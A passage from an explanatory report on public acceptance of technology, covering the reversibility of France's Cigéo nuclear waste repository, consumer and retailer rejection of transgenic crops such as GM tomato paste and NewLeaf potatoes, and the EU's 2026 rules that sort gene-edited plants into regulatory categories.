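France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, has since given reversibility constitutional weight. *N° 2023-1066 QPC* (2023) upheld the provision and held that legislators whose measures may cause serious and lasting harm to the environment must preserve later generations' freedom of choice. Global Chance (2024), a group critical of the nuclear industry, pointed out that the court had taken Cigéo's reversibility for granted, and checked the licence application to see whether that was justified.

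### What changed in the design

In a repository that nobody expects to reopen, machines only have to put packages in, but at Cigéo they must also be able to take them out, perhaps a century later. The packages therefore need standard shapes, walls strong enough to survive ageing and repeated handling, and enough space around each one for a machine to grip it.

The high-level packages would sit end to end in narrow horizontal tubes more than 100 metres long, and the intermediate-level ones in large galleries. The clay seals its own cracks, but it also squeezes any hole in it, so the tubes and galleries must resist that pressure for over 100 years. The rails and remote-controlled machines must keep working too. Amblard and Salmon expect the outsides of the packages to oxidise, which would make them harder to pull out, although robots might be able to clean them first. The safety authority has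 asked Andra to clarify how the packages will remain intact for the whole operating period.

Andra would also build, fill and close the repository in stages, and it must review reversibility at least every five years. The nuclear safety authority, ASN (2016), wanted the design to be adaptable to new science and to changes in energy policy, such as a decision to bury spent fuel without reprocessing it. Andra has studied whether Cigéo could take waste from six new reactors, or from existing reactors that run for 60 years. It found no new kind of obstacle, though the licence would not cover that waste.

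It is hard to say how much of this is due to reversibility. Filling Cigéo would take about a century in any case, partly because high-level waste must cool for decades before burial, and the first of it would be buried only in about 2080. Even a one-way repository would need strong linings and remote handling for that long. The government put the full cost at €37 billion in 2026, up from €25 billion in 2016, according to Amblard and Salmon, while Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) gave €33.36 billion. Neither figure lists the cost of reversibility separately, and Boursorama reported that no funding covers taking packages back.

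### The case for sealing early and the case for waiting

A designer who minimised only the calculated risk would probably seal each tunnel as soon as it was full. Until the repository closes, its safety depends on ventilation, monitoring and repairs, which deep disposal was supposed to make unnecessary. Experts widely regard the operating period, which could last 150 years, as more dangerous than the very long period after closure.

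One reason is fire, since about 18% of the waste planned for Cigéo is set in bitumen, which burns. Andra expects no fire after closure because there would be no oxygen left, but an open gallery has plenty. Containing radioactivity and preventing fire also require air to flow in opposite directions. Andra expects to finish a programme on the safety of the bitumen packages in 2029, and may not be able to include them in Cigéo.

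Hydrogen is another hazard. Radiation breaks down material in some intermediate-level packages and releases hydrogen, which Andra plans to clear by ventilation. The metal parts of the high-level tubes would release more as they corrode. Closing early would not necessarily solve the problem, because IRSN was also not satisfied that Andra could control the explosion risk during and after closure of the intermediate-level galleries.

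During retrieval, a machine could drop or damage a package, and workers would receive some radiation. Jean-Paul Minon, a member of the national commission that evaluates French waste research, told Parliament in December 2025 that any decision to retrieve waste must therefore be justified. Andra likewise holds that retrieval must bring some advantage over leaving the waste where it is. Amblard and Salmon noted that some people will find this requirement contrary to the spirit of the law.

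Cost is a weaker objection. France's Court of Auditors calculated in 2012 that doubling the estimated cost of Cigéo would add only about 1% to the yearly cost of producing nuclear electricity. The more serious worry is that a war or an economic collapse could leave the tunnels unsealed with nobody to maintain them. At the safety authority's request, Andra has agreed to study this situation, including whether it could close the site early to limit the harm.

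Defenders of reversibility reply that the people who build Cigéo may make mistakes. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, who chaired Parliament's science office in 2016, wanted later generations to be able to stop, continue or change the project for 100 years. France had already had problems with StocaMine, an underground store for toxic but non-nuclear waste that opened in an old potash mine in Alsace in 1999. Its operators accepted prohibited waste, and a fire ended deliveries in 2002.

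StocaMine was also supposed to be reversible, and some of those involved had encouraged the public to think the waste would stay only temporarily. But records of what was stored where were unreliable, containers had deteriorated and the galleries were slowly closing in. StocaMine supports the case for retrievable storage, and shows that a legal promise of it is of little use unless engineers design for it from the start.

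Reversibility would help only with mistakes that people notice in time. The plans for Cigéo allow for retrieval only until the site closes, in about 2150, and retrieval becomes harder with each stage of closure. The highest calculated dose comes some 710,000 years after burial. During the century or so of operation, people could discover damaged packages or clay that behaves unexpectedly, but not a slow leak. Scientists would also have that time to correct the calculations.

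The local information committee at Bure has already hired a German expert, Matthias Niemeyer, to check Andra's scenarios for the period after closure. He raised 179 questions, and after months of discussion thought that four still lacked a satisfactory answer. Some of the values Andra used to calculate the dose to people from radioactivity in the environment differed from the German and Swiss ones by a factor of eight. Andra had also left out irrigated pasture, which could carry radioactivity into milk and meat. Niemeyer considered these points secondary to the safety of the project as a whole.

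The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency tried to reconcile the two positions. The 50 contributions to a conference it sponsored in December 2010 presented reversibility and retrievability as a process that meets ethical duties and the need for precaution without compromising safety. On this view, reversibility is a way to make decisions in stages rather than a plan to bring the waste back. This view doesn't settle how much extra operating risk is worth accepting to preserve choice, which is an ethical question.

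### The licence in late 2026

In 2006 the Assemblée nationale was working towards an application that officials could examine in 2015, but Andra did not apply for its licence until January 2023. The safety authority, which had merged with IRSN to become ASNR, gave a favourable opinion in November 2025, with more evidence due at later stages. A public inquiry ran from 18 May to 16 July 2026.

La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo* reported 1,528 contributions in favour and 1,548 against. People chose whether to take part, so these counts don't show what most residents think. The inquiry commission supported the project in September, with two reservations. It wanted Andra's reversibility reviews sent to Parliament every five years and the pilot phase limited to 6,000 packages. It also recommended further work on long-term storage, one of the options from 1991.

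The government must still submit a draft decree to the safety authority and to the Conseil d'État, its legal adviser. Local businesses hope for a decree before the presidential election in 2027. The Autorité environnementale, in *Demande d'autorisation de création du centre de stockage de déchets radioactifs Cigéo*, gives 2028 as the date. The first radioactive packages would go underground in about 2050.

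### Whether reversibility won people over

Reversibility helped restart the French programme after 1990 because it let Parliament continue research on deep disposal without committing to permanent burial. There is much less evidence that it persuaded people near the site. Amblard and Salmon found that residents within about 50 kilometres took an interest in Cigéo and could visit the laboratory, while people further away were mostly indifferent, but this is an impression from interviews with officials and committee members, not a survey. Demonstrations have continued, and both supporters and opponents of nuclear power complained of too many consultations and documents.

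Money and jobs also affect local opinion. Two public bodies that support development around Cigéo, one in each host département, have €30 million each, and Andra expects 2,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. Opponents say the agency is buying consent. The design may also reflect such bargaining. Packages would travel down a long sloping tunnel from Haute-Marne to a repository in the Meuse, so both départements would receive tax revenue. Andra says it chose a slope because a slope makes it easier to prove that a package can't fall to the bottom.

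Trust also depends on how officials behave. The government brought the 2026 inquiry forward from the autumn without consulting the people involved, although residents had reportedly been promised an autumn date. The national committee on nuclear transparency publicly regretted the decision. In ANCCLI's *La réversibilité et la récupérabilité* (2017), local information committees had asked for broader participation in decisions. A promise to review Cigéo every five years until 2150 will reassure people only if they trust those who will carry out the reviews.

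Sweden approved its repository without a legal minimum period of reversibility. The country has no suitable clay, so its waste company, SKB, chose granite. Granite can crack and let water through, so SKB designed copper canisters to hold the fuel. After protests against test drilling in the 1980s, SKB looked for municipalities willing to take part. Storuman and Malå voted no in referendums in the 1990s, and SKB left. Östhammar's council voted in favour in 2020, and the government approved the repository in 2022.

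The comparison suggests that a real chance to refuse can matter more than a chance to undo the decision later. But the voting rules may explain less of the difference than they seem to, because Östhammar already had a nuclear power station at Forsmark, which brought jobs and familiarity, and Bure had no station. The National Academies committee lists some degree of local control among the things people ask about when a project comes to their area. Reversibility gives control mainly to future Parliaments. The councils around Bure can give an opinion on Cigéo but cannot veto it.

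## Transgenic crops rebuilt or dropped under public pressure

Shoppers can refuse a food if it is labelled, whereas people near a planned waste repository can't easily avoid the site. In Britain, labelled paste from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes sold well for more than two years and then disappeared from supermarkets, although no regulator had found it harmful.

### Putting a new gene into a plant

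A transgenic plant carries a gene from another organism, usually one that it could not cross with. Plant scientists often insert the gene using a soil bacterium, *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*. In nature, this bacterium copies a small piece of its DNA into a plant's cells, and the plant grows a tumour that feeds the bacterium. Scientists replace the tumour genes with the gene they want and a stretch of DNA that switches it on, then let the bacterium infect pieces of leaf or stem in a dish.

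Only a small fraction of the cells take up the new DNA, and they look the same as the rest. Scientists therefore insert a *selectable marker* gene beside the useful one. The most common marker, *nptII*, comes from bacteria and makes an enzyme that disables the antibiotics kanamycin and neomycin. When scientists add kanamycin to the dish, cells without the new DNA die or stop growing. The survivors grow into whole plants, and scientists keep the few that have a working copy of the useful gene and are otherwise normal. The marker is no longer needed by then, but it remains in nearly every cell of the plant and passes to its offspring.

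The first transgenic crop on the market was the Flavr Savr tomato, from the Californian company Calgene. Tomatoes soften partly because an enzyme dissolves the pectin in their cell walls. *The case of the FLAVR SAVR tomato* (2000) describes how Calgene inserted a reversed copy of the tomato's own gene for this enzyme, which cut the amount of enzyme to as little as 1% of normal. The fruit could then ripen on the vine and still survive the journey to the shop. The useful gene came from a tomato, so the bacterial marker gene was one of the few foreign parts.

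The US Food and Drug Administration approved the marker in May 1994, reasoning that kanamycin-resistant bacteria were already so common in soil and the gut that the tomato would make no difference, and that an allergic reaction to the marker's protein was highly unlikely. Americans bought the tomato eagerly, but it cost too much to grow and distribute, and Calgene never made a profit from it.

### Tomato paste goes on sale and disappears

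In February 1996 the British company Zeneca launched a paste made from similar tomatoes, grown in California under licence. Sainsbury's put it in 100 stores, according to the Sainsbury Archive's *Genetically Modified Tomato Puree* (1996), and the rival chain Safeway sold it too. The cans were prominently labelled, leaflets nearby explained the technique, and the paste cost about a fifth less than ordinary paste. Times Higher Education's *A puree genius at his work* reported sales of 1.6 million cans in two and a half years. In some stores the GM paste outsold conventional paste.

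GM soya had a worse reception. The British government had approved both it and the paste in February 1995, but GM and ordinary soya reached food factories mixed together and unlabelled. Midgley (1997), in *Unnaturally concerned*, observed that shoppers had seemed untroubled by the paste and that the dispute made headlines only when they learned about the soya. Labelling of soya was voluntary until a European rule took effect on 1 September 1998, as a minister told the UK Parliament.

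In August 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said in a British television broadcast that GM potatoes had affected rats in his laboratory, and that the process of genetic engineering itself could be to blame. Sales of GM tomato paste fell steeply that autumn, which a House of Commons committee later attributed to the broadcast and the coverage that followed. Independent analysts whom Pusztai had commissioned found that his data did not support what he had said on air.

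The committee's explanation fits the dates, but the labelling rule also came into force that autumn and put the words "genetically modified" on many more packets. Britons also had reason to doubt official reassurance, because in March 1996 ministers had conceded that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of saying that beef was safe. That admission can't explain the timing by itself, because the paste sold well for two more years, but it may have made Pusztai's claim easier to believe.

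Retailers then made the decision for all their customers. The frozen-food chain Iceland had already announced that it would keep GM ingredients out of its own-label food from 1 May 1998. Marks & Spencer removed all GM food from its shelves in 1999. Sainsbury's and Safeway dropped GM ingredients from their own brands because some customers had voiced concerns, not because the chains doubted the food's safety. According to The Conversation, they didn't reorder their GM tomato paste when it ran out. A supermarket earned little from any one GM ingredient and risked losing customers to a rival that advertised its absence, so it had reason to withdraw the food even if most shoppers didn't mind.

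Governments also stopped approving new GM crops. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and traceability. People call this halt a *de facto* moratorium because no law imposed it. The EU approved no new GM crop for food or farming between October 1998 and May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel held in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules but did not rule on whether GM food was safe.

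### What Europeans told pollsters

The Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, asked people in five surveys between 1996 and 2010 whether they agreed that GM food should be encouraged. In 2010 the interviewer first described it as food from plants or micro-organisms with altered genes, for example to resist disease, grow faster or improve in quality. These are the percentages who agreed, leaving out people with no opinion:

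| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 32 |
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |

Support for GM food fell a long way in most of Western Europe, but it hardly changed in Denmark, and Austrians were sceptical before the controversy began. British support fell sharply after the paste's launch but had recovered about half the loss by 2010, when it was the highest in the EU. British supermarkets still didn't bring the paste back. Across the EU, 27% of people with an opinion agreed in 2010 that GM food should be encouraged.

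That was the last survey in the series. In 2019 a Eurobarometer for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) asked people to pick their main worries about food from a list, and 27% chose GM ingredients, well behind antibiotic residues in meat and pesticide residues. The questions differ too much from the earlier ones to tell whether opposition had softened.

Over the same years, food-safety assessors kept concluding that the GM foods they had approved were as safe to eat as conventional ones, while support in Greece fell by four-fifths. By the test in the first section, acceptance was at least partly independent of technical risk.

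Most people who opposed GM food thought it unsafe. In 2010 perceived safety was by far the strongest predictor of support. Perceived benefit, unease about unnaturalness and a sense that some people would gain at others' expense were weaker predictors. This doesn't prove that fear of harm caused the opposition, because people who dislike GM food for other reasons, or who distrust the assessors, are also likely to tell a pollster that it's unsafe.

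The 2010 survey also covered apples that resist disease and need less spraying. One kind had a resistance gene from "another species such as a bacterium or animal", and another had a gene from wild crab apples, which can cross with ordinary apple trees. Of those with an opinion, 33% wanted to encourage the first method and 55% the second. Since both kinds would need less pesticide, the origin of the gene apparently mattered a great deal to people, though the mention of animals may have widened the gap.

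### Taking out the antibiotic-resistance genes

People worried that bacteria in the gut or soil might pick up an antibiotic-resistance marker gene from plant remains and then survive treatment with that antibiotic. The gene would first have to survive digestion or decay, enter a bacterium, join its DNA and work there, and each of these steps is unlikely. Even then, the transfer would matter only if it added noticeably to the resistance that bacteria already had.

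Legislators forced the change through Directive 2001/18/EC, which required governments to identify and phase out markers that might harm health or the environment, by the end of 2004 in commercial crops and by the end of 2008 in research trials. The directive did not specify which markers these were. The European Parliament's *Genetically modified organisms GMOs* (2000) records that negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed the timetable in December 2000.

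In its *Opinion of the Scientific Panel on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2004), EFSA judged that gene transfer was very rare for every marker it considered. It sorted the markers into three groups by how common resistance already was and how much doctors and vets relied on the drugs. It saw no reason to restrict *nptII*, but advised against any use, even in field trials, of markers for resistance to amikacin and tetracyclines, because those drugs are important in medicine. The risk assessors therefore gave the directive some support, but not for restricting *nptII*, which was in many of the crops that companies wanted to sell.

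The European Medicines Agency pointed out that the antibiotics affected by *nptII*, the aminoglycosides, were becoming more important in treatment, but EFSA kept to its view of the gene, according to FoodNavigator's *EFSA panel reconfirms opinion on nptII plant gene safety* (2007). Two years later, EFSA's experts on GM crops and on biological hazards reviewed *nptII* and another marker, *aadA*, and concluded that nobody had shown such genes moving from plants to bacteria in natural conditions. Two members wrote minority opinions, as FoodNavigator's *EFSA confirms GM antibiotic-related gene safety* (2009) reported, so the dispute was not only between scientists and the public.

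Plant scientists could produce crops without the marker, but the methods all took more time and work. They could insert the marker at a separate place in the plant's DNA and breed it out in the next generation, add an enzyme that cuts it out, or skip the marker and test very large numbers of shoots for the useful gene. Breeding the marker out was especially unattractive for potatoes. Growers multiply potatoes from tubers because the varieties don't breed true, so a cross that removed the marker would also lose the variety's combination of traits.

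The German company BASF kept the *nptII* marker in Amflora, a potato with altered starch for industrial use, and spent years waiting for permission to grow it. The Commission approved the potato in March 2010. Luxembourg later asked for the decision to be reopened because of the marker, but EFSA found no reason to do so. By then BASF had stopped selling Amflora in Europe, citing a lack of acceptance. In 2013 an EU court annulled the approval on procedural grounds.

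There is no sign that phasing out markers increased public support. Support for GM food was lower in 2010 than in 2002 in almost every country that the Eurobarometer surveyed in both years. This is weak evidence about markers, because the surveys didn't ask about them and few Europeans ever saw a marker-free GM crop on sale.

### Seeds that would not grow again

In March 1998 the American cotton-seed company Delta & Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture patented a way to make a crop produce sterile seed. Campaigners named it "Terminator". Monsanto, then the leading developer of GM crops, announced plans that spring to merge with Delta & Pine Land.

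The patented version added a toxin gene, an enzyme gene and a repressor gene to the plant. The toxin would kill the embryo in a ripening seed, but a piece of DNA in front of the toxin gene kept that gene switched off. The enzyme could cut that piece out, but the repressor stopped the plant from making the enzyme. Before selling the seed, the company would soak it in the antibiotic tetracycline, which disables the repressor. The farmer's crop would then grow normally, but its seed would be dead, so the farmer could sell the harvest but not replant it.

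Sterility would also have limited *gene flow*, the spread of inserted genes to neighbouring crops and wild relatives. Grain spilled at harvest wouldn't sprout the next year. Pollen could still reach a neighbour's field, but the few seeds that formed from it would carry the active toxin gene and die, so the inserted genes would spread no further. The protection would not have been complete, because any seed the tetracycline failed to reach would grow into a plant with fertile offspring.

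A designer asked only to contain inserted genes might therefore have thought Terminator a good idea, but many farmers, environmental groups and aid agencies thought it was a way to make farmers buy seed every year. Halweil reported in *Monsanto drops the terminator* that Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, raised this objection with Monsanto's board in June 1999. He was worried about farmers in Africa, Asia and Latin America, an estimated 80% of whom relied on saved seed. The foundation had long paid for crop research in poor countries, so Monsanto couldn't easily dismiss him as an opponent of biotechnology.

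On 4 October 1999, Monsanto's chief executive promised not to sell sterile-seed technology, crediting Rockefeller Foundation president Conway, other experts and Monsanto's customers (Shapiro, 1999, *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President*). Graham (2001), in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, added that Monsanto's image and share price were suffering and that the controversy might have scared off potential buyers of the company.

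Monsanto gave up little, because it did not yet own the technology, which Shapiro described as at least five years from the market and possibly unworkable. The larger loss was a possible way of containing genes, as other companies also became reluctant to develop it. In 2000 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention recommended that governments not approve field tests of such seeds without adequate scientific data.

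The promise reassured few of Monsanto's critics. Cory Ollikka, president of Canada's National Farmers Union, told The Western Producer that it was "welcome news in a very small sort of way". Shapiro had left open the possibility of plants whose seed would grow but lose the valuable added trait, and ETC Group campaigners objected to that too in *Terminator Terminated?* (1999). Monsanto had other ways to stop farmers from replanting. Its customers signed contracts that forbade them to save seed, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a farmer who replanted the company's patented soybeans had infringed its patent. Farmers who objected to corporate control of seed were right about the company's aim, which a change in the plant did not alter.

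### An insect-resistant potato that buyers refused

In 1995 Monsanto launched NewLeaf, a potato that made its own insecticide. A gene added from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* produced a protein that destroys the gut lining of the Colorado potato beetle, a major pest. According to FSANZ, the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand, the protein harms only a narrow range of beetles, and American farmers had been able to buy sprays based on it since 1989. A version of NewLeaf launched in 1998 also resisted a virus that insects spread. By one estimate, that version saved growers $141 an acre in Idaho and $164 in the Columbia Basin, mostly on insecticide.

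American plantings of NewLeaf potatoes rose from 10,000 acres in 1996 to about 50,000 in 1999, out of roughly a million acres of potatoes. The largest buyers then began to reject them. Kilman (2000) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that McDonald's and other fast-food chains were quietly telling their suppliers to stop using NewLeaf. J.R. Simplot, which made french fries for McDonald's, told its farmers not to grow it, and so did the crisp maker Frito-Lay. A large grower in North Dakota stopped growing it after Procter & Gamble, which bought his potato flakes for Pringles, asked how soon he could supply only conventional ones.

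Most food executives thought the technology safe, Kilman wrote, but worried about customers who didn't. They dropped the GM potato largely because it was the easiest GM crop to drop. Nearly all potatoes were still conventional, whereas about half of American soybeans were genetically modified and went into many foods. Companies went on using those soybeans, though their customers might have liked them no better than the potatoes.

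Monsanto announced in 2001 that it would stop selling NewLeaf. A *Wall Street Journal* report from that March, which the campaign group GMWatch reposted, gave reasons besides public opinion. NewLeaf never had more than 5% of the potato-seed market. Potato prices were low, and many farmers wouldn't pay Monsanto's premium for the seed. Chemical companies had also begun selling a very effective new insecticide. NewLeaf might have stayed a minor crop even if McDonald's had kept buying it, but after the refusals farmers had hardly anywhere to sell it for processing.

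Some shoppers bought genetically modified (GM) potatoes when they had the choice. In 1999 Monsanto advertised fresh NewLeaf potatoes on Prince Edward Island, Canada, as a way to spray less, after pesticides had washed off potato fields there and killed fish. The whole crop sold out at a premium price. The next year McCain, the world's largest maker of frozen potato products, said it would stop processing GM potatoes because it expected consumers to resist them. One season on one island with a pollution problem is weak evidence about the rest of North America, but it shows that a processor's guess about its customers can determine whether a crop succeeds before most of them have had a chance to choose.

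More than ten years later, processors still required an Idaho farmer to certify that his fields had tested free of the NewLeaf gene, according to PotatoPro. Simplot later designed its own GM potatoes, with traits that included reduced bruising, using only potato genes. *Economic and Environmental Benefits of Biotech Potatoes with Traits for Bruise Resistance* (2017) explains that the company did this to avoid problems with consumer acceptance, having seen Monsanto's difficulties.

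When researchers surveyed 180 growers, processors and others in the potato industry in 2009 and 2010, 49% thought consumers would accept a potato with only potato genes, and 17% thought they would accept a transgenic one. The Eurobarometer answers about apples are consistent with this. Even so, Addady (2016) reported in *Fortune* that McDonald's, whose refusal had done the most damage to the earlier transgenic potato, turned down Simplot's potato, which had only potato genes. *Potato* (2025), by the campaign group Canadian Biotechnology Action Network, found only limited sales in the United States and none in Canada. Gene editing takes the approach of avoiding foreign genes further, since it can leave no foreign DNA in the plant.

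### Objections that safety tests could not answer

Many objections to transgenic crops would stand even if all the crops were safe to eat. A farmer can object to buying patented seed every year, and a shopper can want to know how a food was made without believing it is poisonous. A defender of the label on genetically modified tomato paste told Times Higher Education that labelling was about people's right to know, not science or safety. The paste sold well with its label, and public opposition in Britain began with unlabelled soya.

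Some critics were also right about physical effects that food-safety tests don't cover. Between 1999 and 2003, British researchers grew weedkiller-tolerant GM crops beside conventional ones on dozens of farms. The fields of GM beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds and weed seeds, and so less food for insects and birds, while the fields of GM maize had more. The weedkiller caused these differences rather than the inserted gene, but farmers would have bought the crops to use the weedkiller.

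Since 2015, European law has allowed a member state to ban a GM crop from its fields without showing that the crop is dangerous, on grounds such as land use, farm policy or the effect on local farmers. Seventeen countries used this power that year, along with regions of Belgium and the United Kingdom. Spanish farmers still grow an insect-resistant maize that Monsanto developed in the 1990s, but French farmers are not allowed to.

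## Gene-edited crops and the line drawn by European law in 2026

Gene editing lets plant scientists change a crop without leaving DNA from another species in it. Such DNA was one feature of transgenic crops that many Europeans disliked, but from 2018 European Union (EU) law treated edited and transgenic plants alike. In June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that, from July 2028, will exempt many edited plants from its rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and keep others under them. The line between the two groups only partly reflects technical risk.

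### Why an edited plant can match a conventional one

Older methods insert a gene at a more or less random place in the plant's DNA, whereas gene editing changes a chosen place. The best-known tool, CRISPR, pairs an enzyme that cuts DNA with a short piece of RNA that matches the target. The enzyme cuts there and the cell repairs the break, often losing or gaining a few nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Such a change inside a gene often disables it. Scientists can also supply a template so that the cell copies a particular sequence into the break.

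EU law calls such changes *targeted mutagenesis* and covers them together with *cisgenesis*, which inserts genetic material from the same species or one that breeders could cross with it. Scientists often begin by inserting the gene for the cutting enzyme, which makes the plant temporarily transgenic, and then breed that gene out. Removing it this way requires crossing, which would spoil a potato variety, so scientists can put the enzyme itself into potato cells.

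Plants also mutate naturally, and breeders have used radiation to speed this up since the 1950s. If four letters are missing from a gene, a laboratory can detect the gap but can't tell whether sunlight, radiation or CRISPR caused it. The EU's network of GMO laboratories reported in 2023 that when plants have identical DNA sequences, no test can tell how each was produced. Laboratories can usually recognise a transgenic plant by the foreign sequence in its DNA.

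### From the 2018 ruling to the 2026 regulation

The EU's 2001 directive on GMOs exempted plants made by mutagenesis, and the biotech industry argued that gene editing was little different from what radiation or nature does. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other associations disagreed, and their case reached the EU's highest court. *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018) announced the court's ruling on 25 July that the exemption covered only techniques with a long safety record, so edited plants fell under the full GMO rules.

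According to the passages quoted in Gènéthique's *GMO legislation to prevail over new gene editing techniques*, the judges thought the risks of edited plants "might prove to be similar" to those of transgenic plants, and that the new methods could produce varieties far faster than the old ones. They didn't find that edited plants were dangerous. Faster production doesn't make any single plant riskier, though it could put more new plants in the fields before anyone notices a problem with one.

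The European Court of Justice's ruling dismayed many plant scientists. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes a professor named Jansson, who had photographed his edited cabbage the day before the ruling and again afterwards. "It's still the same plant," he said, and asked whether he now had to remove it. European Coordination Via Campesina's *Decision of the European Court of Justice on new GMOs* (2018) called the ruling a historic victory for peasants and citizens.

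In 2019 the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, asked the European Commission to study the problem. The study concluded in 2021 that GMO law was unsuited to these plants, and the Commission proposed new rules in July 2023. Parliament's first position, in 2024, would have required labels on food and banned patents on the plants. Negotiators dropped both demands in a December 2025 compromise, which Parliament approved without amendment on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, Regulation 2026/1388 entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply from 17 July 2028, so edited plants remain under the old rules until then.

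### The criteria for category 1

The *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) covers only plants made by targeted mutagenesis, cisgenesis or both. The finished plant may not contain any genetic material from outside the "gene pool for conventional breeding purposes", which means the species itself and any species that breeders can cross with it. Plants that contain such material stay under the older GMO laws.

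Plants within the regulation's scope fall into category 1 if they meet these criteria:

1. In targeted mutagenesis, a substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 nucleotides, while a deletion may be of any size. Each protein-coding sequence may have at most three of these changes. Changes in introns (stretches that the cell cuts out before it makes the protein) and in regulatory sequences do not count towards the three.
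2. In cisgenesis, a change may insert a continuous DNA sequence that exists in the gene pool, replace one of the plant's own sequences with such a sequence, or flip or move a continuous sequence of the plant's own. The result must also either be a combination of sequences that occurs in the gene pool or leave the plant's existing genes uninterrupted. An interruption that creates a *chimeric* protein, joined from parts of separate genes, breaks the second condition.
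3. All these changes together may not exceed 20 per *monoploid genome*, which is one basic set of chromosomes.

A plant that meets all three criteria still falls into category 2 if breeders intended the changes to make it tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. So does any edited or cisgenic plant that fails a criterion. The two categories carry very different duties:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
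|---|---|---|
| Before field trials or sale | Check against the criteria, with no risk assessment | Risk assessment, then consent or authorisation |
| Seed | "NGT-1" label, identification number and entry in a public database | GMO label |
| Food | No GMO label | GMO label, which may also list the new traits |
| Detection method | None required | Required, with looser standards where a test isn't feasible |
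| Monitoring of environmental effects | No plan required | Plan required, unless the applicant can justify leaving it out |
| National bans on growing | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Organic farming | Banned, but unavoidable traces tolerated | Banned |

The rules for ordinary crops still apply to Category 1 plants. If an edit significantly changes a food's composition in a way that affects its nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances, the food needs a safety assessment under a separate law on novel foods.

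### Risk, familiarity and pesticides

In the regulation's recitals, the legislators explain that they kept transgenic plants under the old law because a foreign gene "might bear specific risks". However, food-safety assessors had repeatedly found approved transgenic crops as safe to eat as conventional ones. The boundary between foreign genes and those in the breeders' gene pool doesn't quite follow nature, because the pool includes species that breeders can cross only by rescuing embryos that would otherwise die, doubling chromosomes artificially or using a third species as a bridge. The boundary largely matches what breeders were already doing, and so what regulators were used to.

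The limits on the size and number of changes also measure resemblance to conventional breeding. A count of edits is a poor measure of danger, because one altered letter can change how a protein works while a long deletion may have no visible effect. The legislators acknowledged that checking the criteria involves no risk assessment. They reasoned that a plant which could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding carries comparable risks. The argument is reasonable when the DNA is identical, since the way a plant was made can't make it more dangerous. It is weaker for a plant with dozens of deliberate changes that nobody has bred, even if each kind of change is familiar.

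The rule about rearranged genes follows technical risk more closely. The European Food Safety Authority had found that plants with reshuffled pieces of DNA, even from the same gene pool, can pose new hazards that plants with an exact copy of a gene do not. The criteria therefore exclude most plants with reshuffled DNA from category 1.

The legislators excluded herbicide-tolerant plants because growing them carelessly can encourage resistant weeds and heavier spraying, "regardless of the breeding technique", in the words of the recital, which also cites the EU's goal of cutting pesticide use. They excluded plants that make an insecticide because these may harm pollinators and other useful insects. Both concerns are about real environmental effects, but the rule applies them to only some of the plants with these traits. A conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant variety, for example, can have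 the same effects but needs no GMO authorisation. Parliament had asked for these exclusions, according to EUbusiness' *EU final go ahead to new GMO techniques for plants*.

The law bans these techniques in organic farming because, according to the recital, whether they fit the principles of organic production needs further consideration. That is a question about what organic farming is for, not about safety. According to the legislators, seed labels protect consumer trust by letting producers avoid edited plants if they want to.

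The debate before the vote was mostly about farming and economic power. *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* (Meunier, 2026) covers it for Inf'OGM, a French outlet critical of GMOs. Jessica Polfjärd, the centre-right member who had negotiated the text, urged colleagues to choose science and innovation. Christophe Clergeau, for the Socialists, warned against handing agriculture to a few multinationals. Silvia Sardone, whose right-wing Patriots group supported edited crops, said the group remained opposed to GMOs but that the new techniques were "entirely different".

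Several amendments would have restored Parliament's 2024 demands. At that stage an amendment needed a majority of all 720 members, and only 663 were present. Meunier reported that some failed very narrowly, so Parliament was more divided over labels and patents than its adoption of the text without changes might suggest.

### Designing a plant to stay in category 1

Breeders can now design plants to meet the criteria. To switch a gene off, they would delete part of it, since deletions have no size limit. To add a long sequence, they would copy it unchanged from a crossable plant and put it where it doesn't interrupt an existing gene. If a protein needed four changes, they might make three and adjust the gene's regulatory sequence instead of making the fourth.

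The offspring of two category 1 plants are also in category 1, without a new check, provided that nobody edits them further. The regulation does not apply the limit of 20 changes per chromosome set to these offspring again. A breeder could therefore apparently edit two plants up to the limit and combine their changes by ordinary crossing, producing a category 1 plant that could not have entered the category directly.

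Suppose a Dutch company wants a potato that bruises less and resists late blight, the disease behind the Irish famine. For blight resistance, it copies a gene from a wild potato that breeders can cross with the cultivated one, along with the DNA that switches the gene on, and inserts it between existing genes. The insertion is thousands of DNA letters long, but the limit of 20 for ordinary insertions doesn't apply because it qualifies as cisgenesis. To reduce bruising, the company makes one small deletion in each of the potato's four copies of a gene for a browning enzyme. That makes five changes in total, and the limit for a potato is 80 because it has four sets of chromosomes.

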